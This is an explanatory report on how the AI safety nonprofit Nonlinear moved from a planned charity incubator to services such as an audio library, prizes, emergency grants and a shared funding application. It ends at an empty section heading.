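# Nonlinear's shift from charity incubator to AI safety services

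## What did Nonlinear set out to do in 2021?

Nonlinear is a small nonprofit that supports work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophic harm. Kat Woods, who had founded several charities, and Emerson Spartz, an internet entrepreneur, announced it as The Nonlinear Fund on 18 March 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site. They planned to research promising ideas, then fund or build organisations to carry them out. Nonlinear later became better known for an audio library, prizes, emergency grants and an application form that AI safety funders shared.

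Most of the forum's readers belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most for the money or time spent. Some are longtermists, who hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists focus on existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and many of them consider advanced AI one of the most serious.

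Nonlinear's launch pitch focused on AI safety, which is narrower than longtermism. Spartz (2021) named AI safety in both the title and the first line of the summary of *Introducing The Nonlinear Fund*. (Some copies of the forum now show Woods's name as Kat Spartz.) Nonlinear later made a broader appeal to people who wanted to start longtermist charities.

### The founders

Woods came from charity incubation, which involves picking ideas for new charities, recruiting founders, and giving them seed money and mentoring. Charity Entrepreneurship does this for global poverty and animal welfare, and Woods introduced herself as one of its co-founders. She was clearly involved early on, but accounts differ on whether she co-founded it. Sarek wrote in *Charity Entrepreneurship's 2020 research plans* that Joey Savoie and Karolina Sarek founded the organisation in June 2018. The charity evaluator GiveWell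 (2019) reported that Joey and Katherine Savoie, as Woods was then called, had stopped running an earlier charity to focus on Charity Entrepreneurship.

Emerson Spartz, who was to help run Nonlinear part time, had experience in media. He founded the Harry Potter fan site MuggleNet at age 12 and later founded Dose, a company whose two main sites drew 50 million visitors a month, according to a profile by the journalism institute Poynter (2016). Dose used software to generate dozens of headlines for the same story and quickly identify which one people clicked. The founders knew how to choose and start charities and how to attract readers, but neither had worked in AI.

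### Four tools, two of them primary

Woods listed four ways of carrying out a vetted idea: grantmaking, advocacy, requests for proposals, and incubating the project in-house. Nonlinear would consider any of them but would mainly use grants and requests for proposals. Incubation was therefore a secondary tool, although it was in the title. Woods did not explain how incubation or advocacy would work, and did not mention recruiting or training founders.

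Most of the post was about requests for proposals (RFPs). An RFP is a public offer to pay whoever presents the best plan for a stated project. The goal can be broad, such as reducing malaria infections in Uganda, or specific, such as handing out 10,000 bednets in one district. Applicants send a plan, a budget and reasons to think they are competent. The funder interviews the strongest applicants, chooses one, and then checks on progress, perhaps monthly or yearly. This takes less management than doing the work in-house.

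Woods thought RFPs would fill a gap in ordinary grantmaking, which can only choose among existing organisations and projects. She asked readers to imagine a programme officer at a large foundation who thinks of a way to make AI safer and has plenty of money to spend on it. The officer finds nobody doing it, or one team that doesn't seem very competent. Leaving the foundation to start the project would waste an influential job, and persuading an existing organisation to take it on is socially difficult. With an RFP, the officer could announce the available funding, which in Woods's example was up to $200,000 for the right team or teams. Suitable organisations that had not known of the funder's interest would then apply, individuals would come forward, and the idea would spread.

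The $200,000 was an example, not a budget, and Nonlinear had no timetable for RFPs or grant rounds. The argument also depends on there being capable teams that need only a signal to start. Woods herself wrote in the comments that a talent shortage was one of the things holding AI safety back. An RFP can advertise funding, but it can do little about a shortage of people able to use it well.

### The spreadsheet method

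The plan depended on picking good ideas, so Nonlinear planned to use Charity Entrepreneurship's research process, including what Woods called the spreadsheet method, which she set out in five steps. The only concrete candidate she offered, in reply to a commenter, was to find personal assistants for leading people in AI safety. She reasoned that the field could make its existing talent more productive as well as recruit more. She published no scores for the idea, so the walk-through here shows only the kind of question one would ask about it at each step.

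1. Analysts collect as many ideas as possible in a spreadsheet. Personal assistants would take one row. Woods meant to fill many others by asking existing AI safety organisations what they wanted done.
2. They choose criteria and give each a column. Woods named cost-effectiveness and "flow-through effects", meaning indirect consequences. For assistants, cost-effectiveness would come down to salaries and hiring costs against the research time freed.
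3. They go through the sheet collecting information on how each idea does on each criterion. Here they would want to know how much of a researcher's week goes on work that someone else could do, and whether researchers would really hand it over.
4. They try to destroy the ideas, looking for contrary evidence or for one consideration that rules an idea out. A natural line of attack is counterfactual impact, the difference a project makes compared with what would have happened without it. If top researchers could easily hire good assistants already, a new service would add little.
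5. They compare the ideas that survive and work out how to get them implemented. Woods already had a form in mind, an organisation that would specialise in hiring assistants and pairing them with experts, and a hiring agency did later grow out of this.

In Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model*, researchers give each criterion a weight and score every idea on every criterion. An idea's total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is its score on a criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. Researchers can first convert the scores to z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations an idea lies above or below the average. Otherwise, a criterion whose scores vary widely counts for more than its weight.

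This weighted model caps how much any one factor can contribute. That matters a good deal for existential risk, because in a plain cost-effectiveness estimate a single huge number, such as the number of lives at stake in human extinction, can outweigh all the others. Charity Entrepreneurship also expected the model to do best where many factors are involved and hard data are scarce, which describes AI safety fairly well. But it warned that the model can make non-numerical judgements look numerical, and in AI safety most of the cells would hold such judgements.

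The method also takes a lot of research time. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2019/2020*, researchers generated around 300 ideas in each of four cause areas and spent 20 minutes on each idea. They then spent two hours each on about 30 ideas per area, and 80 hours each on about ten. The total was about 985 hours per cause area. Woods promised evaluation on a similar scale, "hundreds of hours", though Nonlinear did not yet have full-time researchers.

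In *Using a Spreadsheet to Make Good Decisions*, Hurford described the method's best-known use, choosing a global poverty charity to found. The team started with 30 options, kept the eight with the highest scores, cut those to five after deeper research, and settled on text messages reminding parents in India to have their children vaccinated. Hurford thought the evidence for this idea was strong, but wished the team had talked to experts earlier, because experts could have quickly ruled out weak options.

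The resulting charity was Charity Science Health, which Woods co-founded. GiveWell recommended grants to it in 2016 and 2017, then stopped supporting it in May 2019. In GiveWell's model, the programme was roughly seven times as cost-effective as giving people cash, but GiveWell placed little weight on that model and had been unable to draw broad conclusions about whether text reminders work. The idea survived through the charity's merger with Suvita, which came out of Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme. GiveWell's *Suvita* (2023) concerned a grant that would roughly triple Suvita's budget. The method had thus produced a plausible charity, but the evidence was weaker than the model had suggested, even in a field with trials and measurable outcomes, and AI safety offers far less to measure.

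### Objections in the comments

The highest-rated comment on the announcement scored 85 points, while the announcement scored 71. In that comment, the forum user BrianTan pointed out that neither founder seemed to have a background in technical AI safety research. BrianTan asked how Nonlinear could then judge which interventions mattered, and whether it would do better with a full-time researcher or a co-founder with that background.

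Woods replied that Nonlinear did not intend to do technical work and would focus on the non-technical side for now. She was learning machine learning, mostly to communicate better with experts, and was putting together a technical advisory board. BrianTan, still confused, asked whether "non-technical" described Nonlinear's own research or the projects it would back. This question prompted the personal-assistant example, which BrianTan liked. The confusion came partly from the term "AI safety", which BrianTan had taken to mean only technical research. Another commenter, ofer, noted that people more often use it to cover policy and strategy as well.

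The example answers the objection for similar projects, since nobody needs to understand neural networks to see that a busy researcher could use an assistant. But ranking that idea against others still requires a view of which research matters and whose time is worth most, and for that the founders would have to rely on other people. A third commenter, jackmalde, suggested that Nonlinear adopt this as its model, with established AI safety organisations advising on what to do and Nonlinear doing the legwork. Woods said this was already part of the plan. She wanted Nonlinear to be where people go with a great idea they want to see happen.

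The user MichaelA worried that a newcomer who came across as "naive, slapdash, non-expert, or weird" could damage the reputations and relationships of other people working on AI safety and existential risk. Woods answered that she literally lost sleep over the possibility of doing more harm than good. As an example of her caution, she described a project she had considered the year before and dropped after some experts raised concerns. Their reasoning had not convinced her, but she deferred to them because they knew the area better. MichaelA welcomed this and added the unilateralist's curse as a reason for deferring. When several well-meaning people can each go ahead with a risky project alone, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to act. Woods's reply is decent evidence of her attitude at the time, but it dealt with whether to launch a project and hardly at all with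 how an organisation without experts would come across after launching one.

Another commenter, andyljones, asked what advantage Nonlinear would have over existing funders, particularly the Long-Term Future Fund and Survival and Flourishing. The question got no visible answer. EA Funds (2021) reported in *May 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund had already made 27 grants worth about $1.65 million since November and expected to spend between $3 million and $8 million that year. RFPs were the obvious possible advantage, but MichaelA noted that the Long-Term Future Fund also seemed interested in more "active" grantmaking.

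Several practical questions also went without a visible reply:

- how large the first year's grants would be, and how many months of work each would typically pay for
- how Nonlinear's process would differ from Charity Entrepreneurship's
- whether its scope took in AI governance, other existential risks, or support work such as training camps
- whether "advocacy" meant addressing the general public or writing forum posts for effective altruists
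- whether the founders had approached any future donors

### Advisers, money and staff

To guard against mistakes, Woods relied mainly on a panel of advisers who would vet ideas before launch. Its members were Jonas Vollmer, Spencer Greenberg, Alex Zhu, Robert Miles and David Moss, and she hoped to add people from all the major safety organisations and schools of thought. She did not say whether an adviser could veto a project.

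One donor, whom Woods did not name, was "funding everything". Nonlinear would later raise funds for particular ideas as it found them, and seek unrestricted gifts from people who trusted its research. An RFP as large as the $200,000 example might therefore have had to wait until the founders found someone to fund it.

Staffing was at an equally early stage. The summary referred to "our team of analysts" in the present tense, but further down Woods wrote that Nonlinear *would* have one. In the comments, she explained that Nonlinear was being slow to hire full-time staff because she wanted outside feedback and a more settled strategy first.

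The post did advertise for help, with a deadline of 2 April, but only some of the roles fit the research plan. Nonlinear wanted research analysts and an executive assistant for the founders. It also wanted a video editor for Robert Miles's AI safety videos, someone good at social media, and technical help to automate "cool EA things, like an automatic EA podcast". The podcast did not fit any of the five steps or four tools, except perhaps advocacy. But it shows that the founders were already thinking about audio when they announced the fund, and their audio service, the Nonlinear Library, later became one of the organisation's best-known products.

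## What did the incubation plan produce?

Incubation was a secondary tool for Nonlinear in March 2021, but by 2022 it was the main one, and the plan had become more ambitious. Nonlinear now aimed to launch "dozens" of charities and so increase tenfold the number of talented people working on longtermism. It argued that longtermism had plenty of money and talent but few charities to spend the money and create jobs. Nonlinear would research the best ideas, find founders for them, and connect the founders with mentors and funding.

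The surviving copy of this pitch, on a charity-donation page, is undated. It lists EA Houses, a housing project that Nonlinear launched on 15 April 2022, so this version must be later. It also lists an "EA Hiring Agency", a name that was still a working title in August 2022, so spring or summer 2022 seems most likely. The idea was older, since Woods was already inviting people to join "Nonlinear's incubation program" in January.

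Nonlinear estimated that around 100 people were working to make AI safe, compared with tens of thousands working to make it powerful. If one founder hired 100 people who had not worked on AI safety before, the field would double, but that is a very large organisation for a new founder to build. At the salaries Nonlinear was offering its own founders, $30,000 to $150,000, the staff alone would cost $3 million to $15 million a year. The Long-Term Future Fund's entire expected spending for 2021 fell within that range. There were richer donors, but a founder would have needed to persuade one to fund the organisation.

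The tenfold goal was even more demanding. Starting from 100 people, it meant adding 900, or 25 at each of three dozen charities. It's unclear whether 100 was the right starting point, because the goal was about longtermism and the example was about AI safety. In the example, every new recruit also counts as much as an existing specialist, but Nonlinear argued for its hiring agency on the grounds that a few top researchers matter far more than most people.

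In 2021 Woods said that a talent shortage was holding AI safety back. The new pitch is consistent with that claim only if many able people were waiting for someone to create jobs for them. The shortage would then be of founders, and the plan would depend on finding them.

### The hiring agency

Nonlinear's main attempt to find founders began on 17 January 2022, when *EA needs a hiring agency and Nonlinear will fund you to start one* (Spartz, 2022) invited people to apply to set up a recruitment agency for longtermist organisations. ("Spartz" here again refers to Woods.) The agency would start with personal assistants for individual researchers, then expand to other roles. The plan grew out of the idea Woods had mentioned in the comments ten months earlier.

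Woods wrote that hiring one employee often takes over 200 hours. An agency could write the advert, run the first interviews and test tasks, and send the client a shortlist, so the client would spend only an afternoon on hiring. She gave no source for the 200 hours. That August, Woods and Ace (2022) put the usual figure at a dozen to over 100 hours in *Perhaps the highest leverage meta-skill*, so the saving might be much smaller.

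She thought a recruitment agency was particularly well suited to finding assistants. Most researchers have never hired anyone and find it daunting, whereas an organisation usually has someone with hiring experience. Clients also tend to want similar qualities, such as conscientiousness and initiative, so a recruiter would get better with practice and could reuse the same contacts.

To show how much good assistants could do, Woods offered a calculation that she called "extremely oversimplified". If an assistant raises a researcher's output by 10% on average, ten assistants for the ten top researchers would add 10 × 10% = 100%, the equivalent of one more top researcher.

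The sum leaves out the costs. Let V be the value of a top researcher's work for a year, c the cost of an assistant, and m the value of the time the researcher spends managing that assistant. Ten assistants then add V − 10(c + m). If a fraction q of the researchers would have found equally good assistants anyway, the agency's contribution is only (1 − q) times that amount, minus its running costs.

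Woods also quoted Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, who argued that an hour of an assistant's time could give the researcher an extra hour. Her 10% implies a much smaller gain. If output rises in line with hours worked, a 10% increase on a 40-hour week equals four hours, so a full-time assistant works 40 hours to free up four. That is worthwhile only if the researcher's hour is worth more than ten of the assistant's. It may well be for a leading researcher, but Woods offered no evidence for the 10%. Ten people each doing slightly more work also would not necessarily produce the new ideas that an eleventh might.

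Her check for existing competitors was more thorough:

- BERI, a nonprofit that supports academic researchers, hired assistants but only for a few institutions, and planned to keep it that way.
- CampusPA supplied only remote assistants, which many clients did not want.
- 80,000 Hours had given up recruiting in order to concentrate on fewer things. Niel Bowerman, who worked there, was keen for someone else to take over.
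- Ordinary recruitment agencies lacked contacts among effective altruists.

The fourth step of the spreadsheet method was meant to raise this kind of question, and Woods's answers made a reasonable case that there was a gap. She credited Nonlinear's "research team" with identifying assistants as one of the best uses for an agency, but published no scores or comparison with other ideas.

The successful applicant would get seed funding of up to a year's salary, which Woods put at $30,000 to $150,000 depending on experience, need and the number of good candidates. She and Emerson Spartz would provide mentoring, daily at first and then less often, for one month if the founder was an experienced recruiter and up to six months if not. Recent high-school graduates could apply. Woods said "grit, altruism, and intelligence" mattered most.

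### What became of the agency

On 29 April Woods announced that Nonlinear had found "three stellar people to incubate". One of the agency's founders later gave a fuller account. Four candidates had reached the final round, and the one Nonlinear chose then decided on a different career. Woods encouraged the other three to take on the project together, but warned them that the original funding might not be available. She gave them a small amount of seed money to work on it while they looked for more.

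Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, recommended a $15,000 grant to Nonlinear to incubate the agency. The amount was half the lowest salary Woods had quoted for one founder.

The three founders named their organisation High Impact Recruitment, or HIRe. It offered to advertise jobs, screen candidates, headhunt for difficult roles and advise on hiring. By August, it had moved away from personal assistants, at least temporarily. In a survey of recruitment in effective altruism, Anya and Katie (2022) listed HIRe among the services just starting up and reported that it would concentrate on operations roles at small organisations with little recruiting capacity. Another service, Pineapple Operations, already had a directory of assistants.

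HIRe's first job was to find an executive assistant for Nonlinear. Woods and Ace reported that it more than doubled the number of applicants compared with earlier rounds, but according to the same founder, Nonlinear did not hire anyone from the search. After several months the three founders left for other opportunities, shortly before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

Woods's post still opens with an update that the agency "exists now", which was true in 2022, but the agency did not last. In January 2026 a commenter who was thinking of starting a similar service wrote that it "looks like nothing stuck" and asked why. The commenter also described small organisations that still had no time to run a proper recruitment process, so the need for such an agency apparently remained.

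The founder viewed Nonlinear mostly favourably. Woods had been a good coach and a useful reviewer of grant applications, and left the founders free to run the agency and disagree with her. But Nonlinear gave less help with legal matters, software and fundraising than the founder had expected from an incubator, and nobody had signed a contract. The lack of a contract did little harm because the founders were experienced and got on with Woods. Working without one was still a weak basis for an incubation programme, and a dispute that became public in September 2023 also involved someone Nonlinear had been incubating.

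### EA Houses and other "incubated" projects

The donation page lists three ideas that Nonlinear had incubated "so far": the hiring agency, EA Houses and the Nonlinear Library. Only the agency was an independent organisation with outside founders. Nonlinear itself created and ran the Library, its audio service.

EA Houses began as a public spreadsheet. *EA Houses* (Woods, 2022) described it as a simple experiment to connect effective altruists who had spare rooms with those who needed somewhere to stay. Hosts could offer a room for free, at a reduced rent, or in return for a favor such as looking after a pet. Someone who couldn't afford to give a $50,000 grant might still be able to house a person rent-free. The first listings included Woods and Spartz's house in Puerto Rico, which had room for ten.

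In the comments, Jonas Vollmer, one of the advisers Nonlinear had named in 2021, asked whether it could remove EA Houses entries from people with a history of unwanted sexual advances. Spartz replied that there was "light touch curation" and asked people to report any concerns. Another commenter considered the project a useful nudge but doubted that it would create many new opportunities for guests, since the Long-Term Future Fund would probably pay for the same activities if a guest was promising enough.

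EA Houses lasted. Volunteers built maps and a better database for it, and two hosts reported in September and October 2025 that they had put up guests, one of them over several years. Its overall use is unknown. When someone asked in January 2024, Woods said a few people had told her they used it a lot. She didn't think monitoring was worth setting up, because EA Houses cost almost nothing to keep going. That is reasonable for a cheap noticeboard, but without monitoring there is no way to compare EA Houses with the other things Nonlinear could have done.

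The incubation plan aimed for "dozens" of charities but is known to have produced only one independent organisation, which lasted several months. EA Houses lasted longer, but it didn't employ anybody to work on AI safety, so it could not add to the field in the way the pitch described.

### The promised research and funding rounds

There is also little sign of the research and funding rounds that Woods promised in 2021. The posts listed on the EA Forum's *Nonlinear* page include no research report comparing ideas, no request for proposals and no grant round for projects that came through the spreadsheet method. Nonlinear did offer money through prizes and emergency grants, and it may have done research that it never published.

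The closest match to the incubation plan is the call for hiring-agency founders, which Woods called a "Request for Founders". It resembled a request for proposals, except that Nonlinear was choosing a person to train rather than a proposal. When the first choice dropped out, Nonlinear therefore had no rival proposal to fall back on, only the remaining finalists and less money than it had advertised.

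### Where the money came from and went

Nonlinear's largest known grant was $599,000 for general support from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed it in its round for the first half of 2022, in which advisers and donors estimated how much good extra money would do at each organisation. The EA Forum page also lists $250,000 from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm. That page, last edited in December 2023, describes the $250,000 as received, but it relies on the Future Fund's own list of grants. FTX was bankrupt by the end of 2022, so it is uncertain whether Nonlinear got the full amount.

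Tallinn's grant went to Rethink Charity USA, then Nonlinear's fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that accepts donations for a project. SoonKhen, Rethink Charity USA's former executive director, said this was a "Model C" arrangement, which works much like a grant. Rethink Charity received the money, passed it on according to an agreed budget and monitored progress through reports. Nonlinear remained a separate project, and Rethink Charity's board did not govern it.

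The current legal entity is Nonlinear Inc., based in La Porte, Indiana. It received its tax-exempt ruling in 2023, according to Granted AI's *Nonlinear Inc*. The figures below come from Grantable's *Nonlinear Inc*, a profile compiled from the Form 990 tax returns that US charities file with the IRS.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Grants paid (part of expenses) | Total assets |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
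| 2022 | $611,319 | $60,072 | $53,560 | $551,247 |
| 2023 | $731,646 | $373,980 | $34,410 | $913,852 |
| 2024 | $64,578 | $217,375 | $6,140 | $757,334 |

Lucidodata, another database of these returns, lists the same total revenue and expenses for 2024. The match makes a copying error less likely, but it doesn't show whether the original accounts were right, because both databases use the same filings.

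Nonlinear Inc spent little in 2022, mostly on grants, but grants fell to 9% of its spending in 2023 and under 3% in 2024. Over the three years, grants totaled about $94,000, or 14% of expenses. The only grant in 2024 went to Niagara University in New York. Revenue fell by 91% that year, and almost half of what remained was investment income. Nonlinear Inc's assets could still cover more than three years of spending at the 2024 rate.

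These returns omit Nonlinear's first year and any spending that went through Rethink Charity. In 2022, revenue minus expenses exactly equals total assets, which suggests that Nonlinear Inc started that year with nothing. Adding the donors' grants to the revenue in the table could count the same dollars twice, because Rethink Charity may have passed some of Tallinn's money on to Nonlinear Inc.

Nonlinear Inc's stated mission is still that of an incubator. Charity Navigator's *Nonlinear Inc* gives it as researching high-leverage ideas, then funding and educating entrepreneurs to launch organisations. Woods was not an officer on the 2024 return, whose three officers were Emerson Spartz, Thomas Spartz and Andrew Spartz, who worked 40 hours a week as president for $30,000 a year.

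### How other incubators fared

Other incubators had trouble finding founders too. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, which ran from April 2020 to May 2021 with money from Open Philanthropy, surveyed people interested in starting longtermist organisations. More than 250 replied, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both longtermism and entrepreneurship. The project then gave ten people a ten-week, part-time fellowship. Three teams or individuals received funding offers, and only one took the money and went ahead. In a separate trial, the staff tried to match 15 existing ideas with founders, but only one idea's sponsor got as far as assessing candidates.

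This is direct evidence against the assumption that talent was plentiful, at least for founders. It also suggests that the loss of Nonlinear's first choice was ordinary bad luck in a small pool. The project closed mainly because its own staff left, but they also doubted its value.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, tried incubation in 2023 with a larger team. Snodin, who led the team, reported that the work took about two and a half years of staff time between April and December. The team started with around 300 ideas, seriously considered 19, searched for founders for four, and was about to launch one outside project, which would prepare students for careers in US AI policy. It also ran an advocacy project itself. Snodin then moved the team away from incubation because money was tighter than expected, strong founders were hard to find, and incubating projects was harder in AI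 risk than in other existential risks. Founders needed knowledge and contacts in the field, and some of the best ideas would have suited an existing organisation better than a new one.

Snodin's team had used a weighted-factor model much like the one Nonlinear planned to follow, and Snodin came to think it was not the best choice. The scores had not differed much from the team's first impressions, and the team had known too little about each project when scoring it. Snodin thought it would have been better to learn in depth what the leading people in AI risk believed. So even if Nonlinear had carried out its planned method in full, it might not have picked much better projects.

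Catalyze Impact had more success in getting organisations started. Eleven took part in its London pilot in the winter of 2024/25, all with outside founders, and some had already received initial funding through its donor network. Several founders brought projects that grew out of their own research or engineering experience, so Catalyze did not have to find someone willing to adopt an idea from a list. It can't take all the credit for the eleven, however, because TamperSec, which makes security hardware for AI chips, had been working full time since September 2024 and also had support from three other organisations. Completing a pilot is also much easier than surviving for several years.

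One outside launch was therefore a normal result for an early incubator in this field. Nonlinear's shortage of founders was a common problem, and a shortage of money was also common after FTX collapsed. But in January 2022, when Nonlinear still considered funding plentiful, it had advertised a guaranteed salary. Within months it was offering the remaining finalists a small sum and no contract.

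## What services did Nonlinear run, and how did they work?

On 19 October 2021, Nonlinear announced the Nonlinear Library, a service that turned online posts into podcast episodes. It needed no outside founder, unlike the hiring agency, whose founders Nonlinear advertised for three months later.

### The Nonlinear Library

The Library used text-to-speech software to read out posts from the EA Forum, LessWrong (a forum about rationality and AI) and the Alignment Forum, which carries more technical work on AI safety. People could listen in their usual podcast app. The software converted any post that reached 25 upvotes on the EA Forum or 30 on LessWrong. Alignment Forum posts had no minimum because there were so few of them.

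In the launch post, Nonlinear argued that research usually achieves nothing if nobody reads it, and that researchers neglect promotion because they would rather do more research. In its made-up example, a researcher spends 100 hours on a report that does $1,000 of good for each relevant person who reads it. The report gets 500 views on the EA Forum and a fifth of visitors finish it, so 100 readers produce $100,000 of good, or $1,000 per hour of work. An hour spent sharing links brings in another 100 readers, and an audio version brings in another 100 listeners at almost no cost. This raises the total to $300,000 for 101 hours, nearly three times as much per hour.

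The audio version adds its full $100,000 only if none of those listeners would have read the report anyway. If half of them would have, it adds $50,000. The example also assumes that someone half-listening on a commute gets as much from a report as someone reading it.

But the Library was so cheap that far smaller gains could make it worthwhile. An episode cost about $1 with software, compared with at least $30 for a human reader. One commenter later counted 5,791 episodes over two years on a podcast index. At those prices, they would have cost about $5,800 with software and $174,000 or more with people, not counting staff time to set up the system. Nonlinear also liked that the Library would mostly run itself, which it called "passive impact". And nobody had to guess which research would turn out to matter, because the Library covered most of the popular posts.

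Nonlinear did not ask authors for permission, but they could fill in a form to remove one post or all of their work. When a commenter asked about consent, Woods replied that asking everyone "just wouldn't feasibly happen" and that more than 99.9% of authors would be thrilled to reach more people. A user named Kirsten answered, "That is not how copyright works Kat!" Another commenter, alex lawsen, suggested that the software could message each author and publish only after getting a yes. Someone replied that they would probably miss at least a fifth of such messages. If other authors missed a similar share, asking first would have shrunk the Library without ruining it.

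Commenters also disagreed about whether the recordings were legal. One thought fair use might cover them, since authors don't normally make money from forum posts. Another doubted it, because the Library reproduced whole posts without commenting on them. A third compared the Library to a browser extension that reads pages aloud, which few people would object to. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an extension reads to one person, while the Library published recordings under its own name. The opt-out form was little help to authors who had never heard of the Library.

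Some listeners were very enthusiastic. One had played six posts at 5 a.m. while walking a baby to sleep. Another wrote, three months after the launch, that the Library had replaced "almost all my more vapid listening" and let them get through an extra 10 to 20 hours of material a week. Nonlinear's argument depended on this kind of additional listening, though people who comment on a podcast are probably among its keenest users. Others disliked the voice, or found that it ran headings and quotations into the main text. The most common request was for a link to the original post, which Nonlinear struggled to add for technical reasons.

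Nonlinear later added separate feeds for each forum and playlists of roughly 400 of the most upvoted posts on each. One LessWrong user pointed out that the site's top posts included a list of textbooks and the preface to a book, neither of which works well as a standalone recording. Another asked Nonlinear to publish its listening figures so authors could see how much attention their posts got. The announcements don't include these figures, so the audience size is unknown.

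In 2023, a company called TYPE III AUDIO worked with the EA Forum team on an official pilot that narrated every new post there, and LessWrong announced the same for its own posts on 20 July. In its *Announcement*, TYPE III AUDIO described the EA Forum project as "Nonlinear Library 2.0" and thanked Woods and the Library team for their advice. The new recordings marked headings and lists, skipped long web addresses and included the links listeners had wanted.

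Nonlinear stopped publishing episodes on 26 September 2024. It explained in a closing notice on The Nonlinear Library (2024) that the forums now had their own audio channels, so further episodes would have no counterfactual impact. This was a good reason to stop, but it had largely applied for more than a year, so most of the Library's own contribution probably came before the summer of 2023.

### Bounties and Superlinear

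Two weeks after announcing the Library, Emerson Spartz began experimenting with bounties, which are payments to whoever completes a stated task. Unlike grants, which are paid before the work is done, bounties are paid only for results. OscarD (2026) argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes suit problems where the funder knows the target but not how to reach it or who is best placed to try. The drawback, as a commenter told Spartz, is that several people may do the same work though only one will be paid.

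Emerson Spartz (2021) asked in *I'll pay you a $1,000 bounty* for ideas for bounties or requests for proposals that would reduce existential risk. He would take the ideas that interested him to people with relevant expertise, and pay $1,000 for any idea that got funded. The bounties could have a goal that anyone could check, or a panel of experts could judge the entries, which would make it harder to win by following the rules without achieving their purpose.

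People had until 15 November to send in ideas. Some proposed small rewards for finding mistakes in influential reports. Another suggestion was to offer a leading mathematician such as Terence Tao $5 million to work on AI safety for a year. David Manheim discussed this with someone at MIRI, an AI safety research institute, who said the field had no well-defined mathematical questions to give such a person. A bounty for the research itself would have the same problem, because judges must be able to recognise a solution.

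Spartz gave an 80% chance that at least one idea would get funding by the end of February 2022, and his median guess was that two would. He didn't report the outcome in the thread. In March 2023 he wrote there that Nonlinear had since built a bounty platform and "paid out a few dozen bounties", but he didn't give a dollar total.

Nonlinear's prize platform, Superlinear, was running by November 2022. Visitors could browse prizes, propose new ones and add money to an existing prize pool. Nonlinear advertised a $500,000 prize fund and planned to give at least ten people up to $50,000 each to spend on their own prize ideas. Outside organisers could also use the platform. One, running an independent prize, asked entrants to submit a public link to their work through a Superlinear claim form and promised a reply within two weeks.

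Superlinear's Truman Prize had a pool of $100,000. It offered $5,000 to $10,000 to people who had let others take the credit for their work so that the work would do more good. Since such work is hard to verify publicly, the prize relied on trusted judges:

1. Someone nominates a person and gives enough detail for an insider to check the story.
2. Superlinear passes a promising nomination to a committee member who knows the field.
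3. That member chooses two more people to help check the facts and decide on the award.
4. All three sign off publicly, but they can keep the winner or the project secret.

The prize took its name from Harry Truman, who supposedly said that you can accomplish a great deal if you don't care who gets the credit. RyanCarey, a forum user, objected that Nonlinear had not asked Truman's family. Nonlinear replied that getting permission could take months and that it would change the name if a descendant complained. Manheim, who had come up with the prize, then looked for an estate that could have given permission and found none. The objection probably mattered little in practice, but Nonlinear had handled it much as it handled copyright, by going ahead and offering to fix any problem later.

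### Emergency funding after FTX

When FTX collapsed in November 2022, people who were counting on grants from its Future Fund had no money coming in. Nonlinear offered them bridge grants of less than $10,000 to tide them over until larger funders could help. It modelled the programme on Fast Grants, which had funded Covid research quickly. The application form took under ten minutes to fill in.

Nonlinear had received a Future Fund grant itself, so commenters asked whether the emergency money might be subject to clawbacks, in which a bankrupt company's administrators recover money it paid out before it failed. Nonlinear said the emergency money came from its operating budget and private donors, and none of it from FTX. After talking to lawyers and investors, Nonlinear was not very worried about clawbacks of small grants. One commenter warned that some claims could reach back further than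 the usual 90 days, but another thought the administrators had much bigger targets.

While the fund was still running, Minh, an intern who worked on it, counted about 40 applications and about ten approvals. Those ten were among the most urgent. About eight applicants needed an answer in less than a week, and one needed it in under three days. The fund later closed and referred people to Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

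Donors made some of the funding decisions. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, put Nonlinear in touch with a few dozen donors. If applicants agreed, Nonlinear put their applications in a database that about 30 donors could see, and the donors discussed them in a chat group. Some donors, including Alexander, preferred to leave the decisions to Nonlinear.

Nonlinear later reported that the group gave out roughly $500,000 in total. If each grant was under $10,000, that would take more than 50 grants, more than the number of applications Minh had counted. Either more people applied later or some donors gave larger amounts.

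Nonlinear also estimated that sharing applications had possibly led to ten times as much money and four times as many recipients. On that estimate, it would have given away about $50,000 by itself, close to the $53,560 in grants on Nonlinear Inc's 2022 tax return, although that figure may include other grants. Most of the $500,000 therefore came from other donors, and Nonlinear's contribution was to find applicants quickly and share their applications with those donors.

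### The Nonlinear Network

Nonlinear then tried to make this sharing permanent. It had spoken to dozens of people who were "earning to give", or taking well-paid jobs to donate. Many wanted to support AI safety projects but did not know where to find them. Applicants often knew of only one or two funders and gave up if those said no.

*Apply to >30 AI safety funders in one application* (KatSpartz, Emerson Spartz and Drew Spartz, 2023) announced the Nonlinear Network on 12 April 2023. The LessWrong version of the post mentions about 30 funders "so far", and the EA Forum version about 50, probably because more funders joined and Nonlinear updated only one of the posts.

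The first round worked as follows:

1. Applicants sent in a proposal, and could paste in one they had already written for another funder. They could ask for anything from a few thousand dollars to several million. The deadline was 17 May, which Nonlinear extended to 24 May to avoid a clash with the deadline for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.
2. Funders applied to join by 24 May.
3. Nonlinear gave the funders access to a database of applications that matched their interests, such as forecasting or interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.
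4. Funders who liked a project contacted the applicant directly or asked Nonlinear to help. They didn't have to send rejections.

Nonlinear welcomed non-technical projects and people who wanted money to learn about AI safety. It left the funding decisions to the funders. According to interview notes published by Manifold Markets, one applicant chose the Network because the application looked simple and would reach a more varied set of funders.

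Nonlinear encouraged people to apply by saying that many funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, accepted more than half of the applications they received. That soon proved far too optimistic for the fund, which accepted 19% of applications (159 of 825) between May 2023 and March 2024, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. But the lower acceptance rate made access to other funders more useful.

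### Would more funders support more harmful projects?

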